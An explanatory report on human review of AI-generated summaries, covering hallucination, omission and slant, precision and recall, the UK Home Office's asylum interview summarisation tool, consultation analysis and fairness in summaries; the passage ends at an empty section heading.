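# Human review of AI-generated summaries before they are acted on

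## What a summarising tool does and what it means to check it

In human review of AI-generated summaries, a computer system condenses interviews, case files, medical records or public comments, and a person checks the summary before anyone acts on it. The appeal is that frontline staff spend hours turning conversations and papers into short written records, which a machine can draft in seconds. In England, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is building such a system, Local Transcribe, for council housing officers. It records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a summary and case notes. MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) contains the usual promise that no AI-generated content will reach a case record without officer review.

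*AI in local government* (2026), a report on how councils use AI, gives the usual reason for confidence in human review, which is that note-taking tools typically produce "good enough" output that officers can easily review. It also acknowledges a lack of robust quantitative evidence on the impact of AI in councils. How easy a review is depends on what the reviewer does and how the tool produced the summary.

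### How a language model produces a summary

A summarising tool condenses a source, which may be one document or several, into a shorter text or a list of themes. The tools covered here run on a large language model, a system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to each word that could follow, with 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", and less for "your" and "that". The program uses these probabilities to pick a word, say "all", adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating the process to produce sentences and eventually pages.

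A language model needs no separate component to summarise. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter, describes the simplest method, which is to give the model an article followed by "tl;dr", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", and let it continue the text. Current models have also gone through instruction-tuning, extra training on instructions and suitable responses to them, so a user can type "Summarise this file". The text that the model continues then includes both the user's wording and the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message and that the user ordinarily never sees.

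Nothing in this loop compares a finished sentence with the source. The source makes some words more likely than others, but so do patterns from the training text and the words the model has already produced. If an early sentence in a summary blames a tenant for damp, the model generates every later sentence as the continuation of a text that blames the tenant. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, says that a public chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer.

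*An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022) traces automatic summarisation back to the 1950s. According to *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), the first systems scored words and sentences and copied out the most relevant ones, which researchers call extractive summarisation. Language models perform abstractive summarisation, which generates new sentences.

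Reviewers have to check extractive and abstractive summaries differently. Every sentence of an extractive summary appears word for word in the source, so a text search will find it, but the program can still copy the wrong sentences, or only one party's. An abstractive summary can combine a remark on page 4 with a date on page 31, which helps a busy reader but can also produce a claim that neither page supports. When the source is several documents, the tool also has to select across them and resolve information that may conflict, as *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) points out, and a dispute file consists largely of conflicting information.

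### From source to record

Using an AI summary to make a decision involves five stages: source, summary, check, decision and record. Judge Christopher McNall described all five in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal case about whether the tax authority should disclose documents to eleven appellants. The source was five written submissions from the two sides, with their enclosures. He used AI to summarise these documents, treated the summaries as a first draft, and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He then granted the application for disclosure in part. The published decision is the record, and in a passage on his use of AI he writes that the judgement applied "has been entirely mine".

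McNall also said he thought this application suited the method because it was a discrete procedural matter, both sides had put their whole case in writing, he had heard no evidence, and nobody's honesty was in question. Few of those conditions hold for an asylum interview or a quarrel between neighbours.

The steps do not always come in that order. With Local Transcribe, the reviewed case note is itself the record, and an officer may base a decision on it months later. A mistake that survives the check then becomes part of the next source. Local Transcribe has an advantage over most arrangements of this kind because the officer took part in the conversation and can test the draft against memory, which an officer who receives other people's papers cannot do.

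### An invented housing file

Suppose a council housing officer must decide whether a landlord has to repair a damp bedroom. The file is 40 pages long. The landlord supplied 30 of them: letters, a log of appointments, a rent account, and a report from a contractor he hired. The tenant supplied ten: a statement, some captioned photographs, and a printout of text messages. The landlord says that the tenant dries laundry indoors, that condensation caused the damage, and that he first heard of any problem in April. The tenant blames a leaking gutter. In a text message on page 36, dated 3 February, the tenant tells the landlord about the gutter.

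The officer's summarising tool condenses the 40 pages into one. The officer must approve that page and then decide, so they are both reviewer and decision-maker, though elsewhere these are often two people. The tenant, who has to live in the bedroom, is the affected person.

### Unsupported claims, omissions and slant

The landlord's log entry for 14 May reads "Visit did not take place", with no reason given. The summary reads "The tenant cancelled the visit on 14 May." This is an unsupported claim, one that the source does not back. Most of the technical literature calls it a hallucination. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) extends the term to claims that the source contradicts, and sorts such errors in summaries of financial texts into ten categories, including facts attached to the wrong party, wrong numbers, flipped negations and invented causes. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a collection of test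 cases for hallucination detectors, includes the pattern seen in the cancelled visit, where a model fills a gap in the source with an assertion. For instance, a restaurant is described as "casual" when its listing has no data on ambience.

Checking a summary means checking whether the source supports it, not whether it is true. If the landlord is lying about April, the sentence "The landlord states that he first heard of the damp in April" is still fully supported. Without the words "the landlord states that", the summary presents one party's assertion as an established fact. Omitting a hedge has a similar effect. If the contractor wrote that condensation was "probably" the cause and the summary reads "condensation caused the damp", *From Tokens to Semantics* counts this as a hallucination, even though only the word "probably" is missing.

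An omission is something in the source that matters to the decision but is missing from the summary. In the housing file, it is the text message on page 36, which casts doubt on the landlord's account of when he knew. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of summaries of hospital records, splits the search for omissions into judging whether a given sentence of the source belongs in the summary and judging whether the summary already covers it. The message on page 36 clearly belongs, but coverage is harder to judge. "The tenant reported the problem more than once" conveys that there was a report but leaves out the date, which is why the message matters. When two clinicians in the study graded how far a summary reflected each of 300 sentences, their agreement score was 0.647, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

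Lin and colleagues argue that omissions are also harder to find than unsupported claims, because the checker has no fixed set of claims to verify. Omissions may be more common too. In one review that Lin and colleagues cite, clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations across 147 summaries. *DRAssist* (2025) used three smaller language models to summarise disputes between two parties. It gives no counts but reports the same pattern, that any single model's summary might miss something important and, in rare cases, might hallucinate.

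Slant is a one-sided choice, weight or wording of facts. For example, the summary might say: "The landlord commissioned an inspection, offered three appointments and supplied a dehumidifier. The tenant remains dissatisfied." The officer could find a page in the file for each item, but a reader would still conclude that the landlord is patient and the tenant impossible to please. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) study this effect in news summaries. They call it framing, which they define as shaping interpretation by selecting, emphasising, omitting and organising information. They compare two sentences that can fit the same facts. The plain one reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model's version describes a "growing scandal" that has hit the country.

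Slant can come from the tool or from the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) finds that models sometimes change the framing of what they summarise. The landlord wrote three quarters of the file, so the summary could be slanted even if the tool kept the original framing.

The faults overlap. If the summary calls the landlord "cooperative" and nothing in the file supports the word, *SHAM-Bench* would count it as a hallucination, while Pastorino and Moosavi treat evaluative wording as one of the signs of framing. Leaving out page 36 is an omission, and leaving out most of the tenant's ten pages is also slant. In practice, the faults differ in how a reviewer fixes them. The reviewer can delete an unsupported claim or add a missing fact, but usually has to rewrite the page to correct slant.

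### Precision, recall and F1

People who test summarising tools usually measure these faults with two numbers: precision, the share of the tool's items that are right, and recall, the share of the right items that the tool found.

Suppose that an experienced officer reads all 40 pages and lists the 12 facts that a good summary would contain. The tool's summary makes 10 claims. Eight match the list, and two have no support in the file. Then

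$$\text{precision} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.80, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67.$$

Unsupported claims lower precision, and omissions lower recall. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) makes the same distinction using sets of factual items, such as numbers and dates, that a program extracts from each text. An item is hallucinated if it appears in the tool's summary but in neither the source nor a reference summary, and omitted if it appears in the reference summary but not in the tool's. Measuring omissions therefore requires a reference, here the officer's list of 12, and someone has to decide what goes on it.

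F1 combines the two numbers by taking their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.67}{0.80 + 0.67} \approx 0.73.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A summary consisting of one correct claim would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/12. The ordinary average of those values is 0.54, but the F1 is 0.15.

None of these figures measures slant. If six of the 12 facts help the landlord and six help the tenant, one summary could include four of each, and another could include all six of the landlord's and two of the tenant's. Both would have eight correct claims, and if each also had two unsupported ones, their precision, recall and F1 would be identical. The figures also don't reflect how important each fact is, so omitting the message of 3 February lowers recall by the same amount as omitting the least important of the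 other 11 facts.

### Three activities called checking

An officer who "checks" the summary may be doing any of three things.

The quickest check is to read the summary and ask whether it makes sense. This catches garbled sentences and contradictions, but not a plausible error such as "The tenant cancelled the visit on 14 May", because tenants do cancel visits. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. In the first phase they rarely noticed invented citation details, and then only by chance, as when one expert spotted errors in their own name. In a later phase, when they had an inventory of error types, five of them found such inventions. Practice may account for part of that gain, but the first phase shows how little even experts catch when they judge by general plausibility.

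Comparing claims with the source is slower. The officer takes each sentence of the summary and looks for the page that supports it. A careful officer will find the cancelled visit this way, but the check won't lead them to page 36, because no sentence in the summary relates to that page.

The third activity is reading the source independently. The officer reads the 40 pages and forms a view of what matters before looking at the summary, or at least reads the pages without using the summary as a guide. In its guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary asks judges to take care that an AI summary is accurate, and separately tells them that they "must always read the underlying documents". However, reading everything uses up the time that the tool was meant to save.

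The order in which a reviewer reads the source and the summary matters, as well as the effort they put in. Lai and colleagues asked 72 people to summarise short texts and gave 48 of them a ready-made summary to edit. One participant read the passage and wrote a summary before looking at the supplied one. Another admitted to deferring to the supplied text, editing a few things but not "add[ing] anything major". Both had the original in front of them, and both supplied summaries were written by people, so the second participant's deference came from having a text to start from, not from a machine having written it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for oneself, can add to this effect.

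MHCLG promises "officer review" without specifying which of these activities it means, and such promises seldom do. We therefore need to ask separately whether the check finds the faults and whether it keeps the judgement with the person who signs. An officer could trace every claim to its page, correct both errors, and still decide the case on the facts that the tool selected. Another could read the file first and reach a view, then overlook a wrong date in the summary that made no difference to that view.

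## How a review is organised: asylum interview summaries in the United Kingdom

MHCLG promises officer review without specifying what the officer has to read. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, is more specific about asylum claims. Its decision-makers, the civil servants who grant or refuse asylum, have a tool that summarises the applicant's interview, and ministers say that these officials must also read all the evidence themselves. An unusual amount of information about this arrangement is public because the Home Office ran pilots and published an evaluation, and MPs and campaigners have since obtained figures on how the tool performed after its roll-out.

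### The tools and the pilots

Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), it is meant to reduce the mental load on decision-makers and help them learn a case or refresh their memory of it more quickly. The underlying model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 briefing by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

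The Home Office says that ACS follows the "human in the loop" principle, meaning that a decision-maker cannot decide a claim using the tool alone. This accurately describes the software, which produces a summary and no verdict. But the principle does not limit how much of the decision-maker's knowledge of a case comes from the summary.

The Home Office piloted the ACS tool in two of its decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Over the two phases, the test groups logged 334 cases and the comparison groups logged 95.

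In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before decision-makers saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had information missing. Officers handled the cases whose summaries were removed in the ordinary way. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how these errors were spread across nationalities, languages and simple or complex cases. The spread matters because errors concentrated in long, complicated accounts would pose a different risk from random ones.

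The evaluation also covers Asylum Policy Search (APS), a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. In its pilot between October and December 2024, 50 decision-makers used APS and 30 did not. Those who used it saved an average of 37 minutes per case. The Home Office designed APS so that officers still need to open the full country note. APS became available to all decision-makers in July 2025, nine months before ACS did.

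### What the pilots measured

Officers with an ACS summary reviewed the interview transcript an average of 23 minutes, or 32%, faster than officers without one. These figures imply an average of about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. Participants logged their own cases, and the Home Office warns that self-reporting may introduce recall errors.

The opinions come from a survey that 26 of the 60 test users answered after the first phase. Only six people answered after the second phase, so the Home Office left their replies out. Of the 26 respondents, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information.

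Another 23% were "not fully confident" in the summaries. That matches six people out of 26, though critics often quote it as the share of caseworkers who distrust the tool. The result is still awkward because a specialist had already approved the summaries those six were judging.

The summaries also gave no references to the transcript. An officer who doubted a sentence had to search up to 50 pages for the passage behind it, and some officers said they therefore saved hardly any time. The Home Office says it deliberately left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and that it could revisit this choice later.

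### The evidence on decision quality and over-reliance

The Home Office concludes that ACS did not affect the quality of decisions. It bases this on a dip-sample of finished decisions, which assessors reviewed using Calibre, the department's system for recording quality assessments. The assessors upheld a similar proportion of decisions made with and without ACS, and when they did not uphold a decision, none of their recorded reasons concerned the tool.

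The evaluation gives no size for the dip-sample, so take the most favourable case and suppose that assessors reviewed all 429 logged decisions. Suppose also that 54% of decisions in each group were sound. That is the share that scored as satisfactory across the main asylum units in the year to October 2025, according to Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would then be

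$$1.96\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46\left(\frac{1}{334}+\frac{1}{95}\right)} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points either way. A tool that cut the share of sound decisions from 54% to 46% could easily have passed unnoticed. If assessors reviewed 30 decisions from each group, the margin would be 25 points. Both margins are probably too narrow, since they treat each case as independent when a handful of officers made all the comparison group's decisions.

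Two other problems would have remained even with more cases. First, when a decision overlooks part of the applicant's account, an assessor must also read the summary to tell whether the officer skimmed the transcript or trusted a summary that left that part out. Second, the test group worked only with summaries that had passed the specialists' checks, so at best the result applies only to ACS with a specialist checking every page of output.

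The evidence on over-reliance is thinner. The Home Office interviewed 11 users after the second phase, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. The main limitation is that people can only report an influence they have noticed. The sample was also small. Even if one in five users would have admitted to being influenced, a sample of 11 would include none of them about 9% of the time.

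According to the evaluation, interviewees also felt that the summary could not influence them because it replaces no stage in the process. But information can influence an officer without replacing a stage. If a colleague tells an officer that a case is about a land dispute, the officer will still read the transcript, but with a land dispute in mind.

The Home Office acknowledges that the pilots were small, that the two units were not meant to represent the others, and that the numbers were too low to test for different outcomes across all groups of applicants. It found no significant difference for the most common nationality. It recommended fixing the limitations it had identified before any full roll-out, monitoring closely in the early stages, and carrying out a full evaluation after deployment.

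### From screening every summary to sampling a few

In April 2026, an MP asked for the error rates of the asylum tools. Alex Norris (2026), the responsible minister, replied with the pilot figures of 9% and 23% in a written answer titled *Asylum*. ACS became operational a week later, on 27 April.

An MP had meanwhile asked what the Home Office was doing to ensure that caseworkers did not receive summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. The pilot's screening had much the same purpose, but Norris did not mention screening in his reply of 28 April. He wrote that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and that assessors regularly check interviews and decisions, including whether the officer considered every document submitted in support. APS also had continuing specialist testing and an inbox where staff could report errors. ACS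 was already live, but "the same approach" for it was still "being set out".

Norris gave an identical reply to another question about how the department was monitoring early use. In a third answer that day, Norris wrote that ACS "has not yet been operationalised" and that follow-up evaluations would come in due course. That question was four days older, so someone may have drafted the answer before the launch.

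The safeguards in the minister's answer apply later than those in the pilot. In the pilot, a specialist checked summaries before decision-makers received them, and any the specialist rejected never reached them. After the roll-out, the decision-maker gets the summary first, so any protection comes from that officer's own reading or from someone who reviews the decision afterwards.

The Home Office's subject matter experts no longer check every summary. Between April and July 2026, they checked 203, according to figures that Open Rights Group obtained and the Electronic Immigration Network reported in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Open Rights Group puts this at 0.3% of the total.

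That percentage is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced. The campaigners based it on an estimated 70,000 cases processed over the four months. That estimate looks high, since Tuckett puts the entire queue for an initial decision at about 58,500 people in October 2025. If ACS produced only 10,000 summaries in those four months, the experts checked 2% of them. On either figure, decision-makers received nearly every summary without an expert having read it.

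Of the 203 summaries, 45 (22%) failed. If the experts drew the sample at random, it is large enough to give a useful estimate of the tool's true failure rate, which is probably between 17% and 28%. Checking a sample does not help applicants whose summaries were not in it.

The 22% failure rate for ACS and the pilot's 9% measure different things, so they do not show whether ACS is performing worse than it did in the pilot. Open Rights Group nevertheless treats the difference as a clear rise. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), an article based partly on the Home Office's replies to freedom of information requests, quotes the newer rule. A summary now fails if the experts judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or below for factual consistency. Some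 of the 45 failed summaries may have been accurate but unhelpful, and the pilot's specialists might have kept those.

The experts also disagree among themselves. Summaries that fail, or that someone flags, go to a second review. Of the 56 reviewed a second time, 30 failed again and 26 passed. Counting only the repeated failures, Open Rights Group calculates a failure rate of 15%, which is still above the pilot's figure.

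The new marking scheme could pass a summary that leaves out important facts. Illingworth reports that one of its five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. The experts score relevance, but a low score cannot fail a summary. Suppose that an applicant describes two arrests, one in 2021 and a worse one in 2023, and the summary mentions only the first. Every sentence is consistent with the transcript, and an officer could well find the summary useful for orientation. It could therefore pass, although the pilot's specialists could have removed it for missing information. A very bad omission might still cause a summary to fail the usefulness test, but that depends on the expert.

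### The quality checks and the inbox

The minister's other safeguards are older than ACS, and Tuckett's inspection shows how they were working just before the tool arrived. Assessors routinely sample 2% of decisions, a target that the Home Office had cut from 3.5%. They score each one from QS1, for high quality, to QS5, where the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns something like safeguarding. The department wants 75% of decisions to score QS1 or QS2, and no main unit was meeting that target. Of about 3,000 decisions sampled in the year to October 2025, 54% did, and 6% scored QS5. (The Home Office's own analysis gave 62% as satisfactory, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two numbers.)

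Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the assessors. Some units had stopped doing this, and where checks on decision assessments took place, only 38% were satisfactory. So if an applicant's summary omits an arrest, there is roughly a one in fifty chance that anyone will sample the decision, and whoever samples it may not be reliable.

According to Illingworth, Norris pointed in June to a monthly check on whether caseworkers read all the evidence, and his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the check does not cover the summaries. It could therefore reveal that a caseworker had ignored a document, but not that ACS had summarised one misleadingly.

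Decision-makers sent the inbox only seven reports about ACS summaries in four months. Illingworth takes this as evidence about the inbox rather than the summaries, because voluntary channels always under-report. That's fair, but if around a fifth of summaries were failing and the tool was in daily use across the asylum system, officers either missed most of the faults or noticed them and did not report them.

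Open Rights Group's claim that there is "no quality assurance" for ACS summaries goes too far, since its own briefing reports the sampling. The group's narrower criticism in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (June 2026), that caseworkers do not have to check the output against the original material, holds up better. The duty to read all the evidence does not fill this gap, because an officer can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary or correcting the summary's errors.

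### Saving reading time while reading everything

Ministers claim that ACS saves 23 minutes per transcript and that decision-makers still read every document. Illingworth argues that these claims are in tension. The pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, so in his view ACS saves time only to the extent that decision-makers read the summary instead of the transcript. Tony Vaughan KC, a Labour MP who chairs the cross-party parliamentary group on refugee issues, made a similar point before the roll-out. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* quotes him as saying that AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents".

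The Home Office says users described the summary as a refresher that oriented them to the basis of the claim. This is a reasonable explanation of how someone could save time without skipping anything. An officer who returns to a case after three weeks may have to reread much of the transcript to remember what the claim depends on, and a one-page summary can replace that second reading without replacing the first. The summary could also speed up the first reading, because 50 pages of questions and answers go faster when the reader knows what the applicant fears and from whom.

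How well this works depends on who conducted the interview. In the inspectors' survey of 252 decision-makers in the summer of 2025, 73% said that their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the officer who interviews the applicant also decides the claim. Like the housing officer with Local Transcribe, that officer can check the summary against memory. But handovers are probably not rare, since on Tuckett's figures 42% of decision-makers left in a year and people typically stayed about 11 months. An officer who takes over a claim first learns the applicant's story from the summary, and so has no memory of the interview to check it against.

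The pilot cannot settle the argument, because participants recorded how long they spent but not how many pages they read. The average saving of 23 minutes could have come from skipping a second reading, from a quicker first one, or from leaving part of the transcript unread, and only the last breaks the rule. The officers who checked the tool most carefully may have saved the least time. In interviews, users who saved little time blamed the missing references, which suggests that they were going back to the transcript to find the passages behind the summary.

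Outside the pilot, officers have strong reasons to rely on the summary instead of reading everything. In the same survey, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, 2% said quality, and most of the rest said both. The Home Office had raised productivity targets in July 2025, and 86% of respondents disagreed that the targets were at the right level. Inspectors also found evidence that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Officers are less likely to follow an instruction to read everything when they are behind on their cases and have a plausible one-page version on the screen.

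Still, without ACS, tired officers rely on their own reading, which was poor before the tool arrived. When Tuckett's inspectors examined 102 case files, they found that officers had often failed to record and weigh the relevant facts properly. A decent summary might help a hurried officer notice something they would have missed. To test this, the Home Office would need to compare decisions made with unscreened summaries against decisions made without summaries, on a much larger scale than the pilots.

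National figures do not isolate the effect of ACS. Open Rights Group calculates that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the mean time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These changes are hard to reconcile with large savings, but decisions can fall because the queue is shorter or because staff have left.

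### What the critics want and how the government has replied

Applicants are well placed to notice if a summary leaves out an arrest, because it happened to them. They can correct the record of their interview, but nobody shows them the summary. Norris confirmed in April that the department gives applicants no details of its processes or tools, and said that AI had not changed this. Open Rights Group objects that applicants therefore cannot challenge a summary of their own words that may have shaped the decision. EIN reported that barristers commissioned by the group concluded in March 2026 that parts of the arrangement are probably unlawful.

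The group also wants to see the tool's prompt, which the Home Office has refused to release. This is a serious gap because a line in the prompt about which facts to prioritise would affect every summary, and no decision-maker could detect it by checking one case.

Its October briefing calls on the Home Office to suspend both tools, commission and publish an independent audit of their accuracy in live use, and invite the Chief Inspector to investigate. Tuckett's report has only one paragraph on AI. When his inspectors ran their survey, only six of the 252 decision-makers had used ACS.

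The government has conceded most of these points slowly or not at all. It rejects an independent audit for now because, in words quoted by Illingworth, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". It says it is completing entries for the public register of government algorithms retrospectively. Norris said in April that the department intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were in operation. He also cited the continuing specialist testing of APS as a safeguard, but EIN reports that by August Turley had confirmed this testing had stopped.

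The Home Office replied again in late October, after Open Rights Group published *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a wider report on AI in the immigration system. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays Guardian coverage, the department said that trained specialists make asylum decisions and that AI only helps them process interview records and country information. It added that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results.

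## How slanted source material becomes a slanted summary

Home Office experts check an asylum summary for factual consistency by comparing it with the interview transcript. If the interviewer never asked about a second arrest, the transcript doesn't mention one, and an accurate summary won't either. The comparison therefore doesn't catch problems already in the transcript.

A summary can also hide signs of slant that were visible in the source. When 30 of 40 pages carry the landlord's letterhead, an officer can see that one side wrote most of the file. A one-page summary in a uniform style doesn't show this, even if nearly every fact in it comes from those 30 pages.

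A faithful summary can still be slanted because of who contributed to the source, how someone recorded their words, which documents the search selected, or how the user worded the request. A model can also introduce slant when summarizing a balanced source, but that is a separate fault.

### Who is in the source

Britain's Department for Transport runs around 55 public consultations a year, and some attract hundreds of thousands of responses. Its Consultation Analysis Tool uses language models to list the themes in written answers and mark which responses mention each one. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) warns that respondents generally select themselves, so the share who raise a theme is not the share of the public who hold that view.

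Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 7,000 support a new bus lane and 3,000 oppose it. Opponents feel more strongly, so 10% of them reply to the consultation, compared with 2% of supporters. The council receives 300 objections and 140 messages of support. A summary that reads "68% of respondents opposed the bus lane" is correct, although 70% of the town's adults support it.

The department's internal guidance encourages analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage. This avoids false precision, but a reader who assumes the respondents represent the town will still be misled. Even a narrow confidence interval from the tool cannot correct for the 9,560 adults who didn't reply, because it is calculated only from the 440 replies.

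An organised letter campaign distorts the count further. If a residents' group persuades another 400 people to send the same letter opposing the lane, opposition rises to 83% of responses without any new arguments. If the tool merges identical letters into one, the summary barely reflects the 400 people who sent them. The council needs to know both how many people wrote and how many distinct arguments they made.

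A model may also exaggerate an imbalance in its source material. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) warns that models tend to give majority views too much weight when nobody controls the mix of inputs. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured something similar, using 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing life. Each person was also asked whether most of the country would disagree with them. Models then summarised the opinions, and a scoring program trained on human ratings graded how well each summary represented each person, from 0 to 1.

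People who thought they were in a minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Randomly drawn comparison groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. A gap of 0.08 is modest, but about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models the researchers ranked. The scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters, with a correlation of about 0.48. People who thought they were in a minority also tended to write hesitantly, which may make their views harder for anyone to summarise.

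### The housing file, weighted two ways

Suppose that the summary of the housing file has room for eight facts. A tool that weights by volume gives the landlord 8 × 30/40 = 6 of them and the tenant 2. Its summary might read:

> The landlord says that he first heard of the damp in April and that the tenant dries laundry indoors. His contractor found that condensation was probably the cause. The landlord offered three appointments, supplied a dehumidifier, and logged a visit on 14 May that did not take place. The tenant blames a leaking gutter and has supplied photographs.

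A tool that weights by party gives each side four:

> The landlord says he first heard of the damp in April and that the tenant dries laundry indoors. His contractor found that condensation was probably the cause. The landlord offered three appointments. The tenant blames a leaking gutter, has supplied photographs, and says the wall is wettest after rain. The tenant told the landlord about the gutter in a text message dated 3 February.

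An officer who checks either summary against the file will find a page that supports every fact, so both pass. But the first describes a landlord who responded promptly to a complaint in April, while the second suggests he had known for two months. If the file contains six relevant facts from the tenant and the tool picks among them at random, the February message has a one in three chance of appearing in the first summary and two in three in the second.

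Researchers have names for these two weightings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, define ratio fairness as giving each group the same share of the summary as it has of the source, and equal fairness as giving every group the same share. Their test counts a summary as unfair if, for any group,

$$\text{share of summary} < 0.8 \times \text{target share}.$$

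They measure shares in words, but this example uses facts and pages. Under ratio fairness, the landlord's target is 0.75, so he needs at least 0.60 of the summary. The party-weighted version fails because it gives him 0.50. Under equal fairness, each side needs at least 0.40, so the volume-weighted version fails because it gives the tenant 0.25. The test can therefore reject either summary, depending on which target someone chose beforehand.

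Zhang and colleagues used ratio fairness in their experiments, reasoning that a summary should shorten a text while keeping its proportions. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018), an earlier study of fairness in summaries, does not call any one notion of fairness better, because different uses may need different ones.

Ratio fairness suits a collection of product reviews, where each review is one customer's opinion. In a dispute, it favors whoever submits the most pages. If the landlord adds 20 pages of appointment letters, the tenant's share of the file falls from a quarter to a sixth, so a summary of eight facts would include about one of the tenant's. In a consultation with 1,000 residents and one developer, equal fairness would give the developer half the summary. Even between two parties, it can give an unfounded complaint as much space as a documented one. Neither formula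 guarantees that the summary will include the message on page 36, which the officer needs most.

The order of the documents in a file may also matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that summaries of several news articles lean towards the article that comes first. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that order had no meaningful effect when the sources were collections of short opinions, but a housing file is more like a handful of articles than hundreds of comments.

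### How someone recorded the source

Suppose an asylum officer asks, "So you left because of the land dispute?" and the applicant replies, "Yes, and the police were looking for me." A summary might read "The applicant left because of a land dispute." The transcript supports that sentence, but the words came from the officer. If the officer had asked "Why did you leave?", the applicant might have mentioned the police first. A reviewer can notice this only by reading the question and answer in the transcript, because the summary merges them.

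An interpreter's error is harder to find. If the interpreter turns "my cousin" into "my brother", the English transcript contains "my brother", and so does an accurate summary. When the applicant later submits a letter from the cousin, it appears to contradict the transcript. Comparing the summary with the transcript won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to listen to the recording or ask the applicant.

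Medical notes often contain judgements about the patient. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of common types of hospital note. Staff then copy this language into later notes, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out, so one person's irritation can reach every later reader. Social-care notes can contain judgements too. "Mother failed to engage" and "Mother missed two appointments because she was working nights" could describe the same events.

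In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how stigmatising wording affects nine language models. They wrote case descriptions for sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, each in a neutral version and in versions with between one and 21 stigmatising passages. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral version "is insisting" on it in a stigmatising one. Vital signs and laboratory results were the same in every version. The models chose among four treatment options, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the fullest care.

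All nine models favoured less intensive care when the notes were stigmatising. A single stigmatising sentence shifted their choices, and more sentences shifted them further. The wording mattered far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race.

Some of the paired passages differ in content as well as tone. One version describes a patient as "narcotic dependent" and often in the emergency department. The neutral version reports 8 to 10 pain crises a year that typically require opioids, which explains the visits. Part of the effect may come from this missing information. That still matters for summaries, because a tool cannot restore an explanation missing from the note.

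The experiment tested treatment choices, not summaries, but one attempted remedy resembles summarising. Huang and colleagues had models rewrite the notes in neutral language, keeping all the clinical information, and then choose a treatment from their own rewrites. This worked less well than having the models reason for longer before answering, which reduced the bias but did not remove it. The researchers tried both remedies only on the most biased model for each condition, but the result suggests that a model can paraphrase a note and keep much of its slant.

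Returning to the original notes does not fully protect a human reviewer either. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which doctors who read stigmatising notes also chose less aggressive treatment.

### Which documents the tool reads

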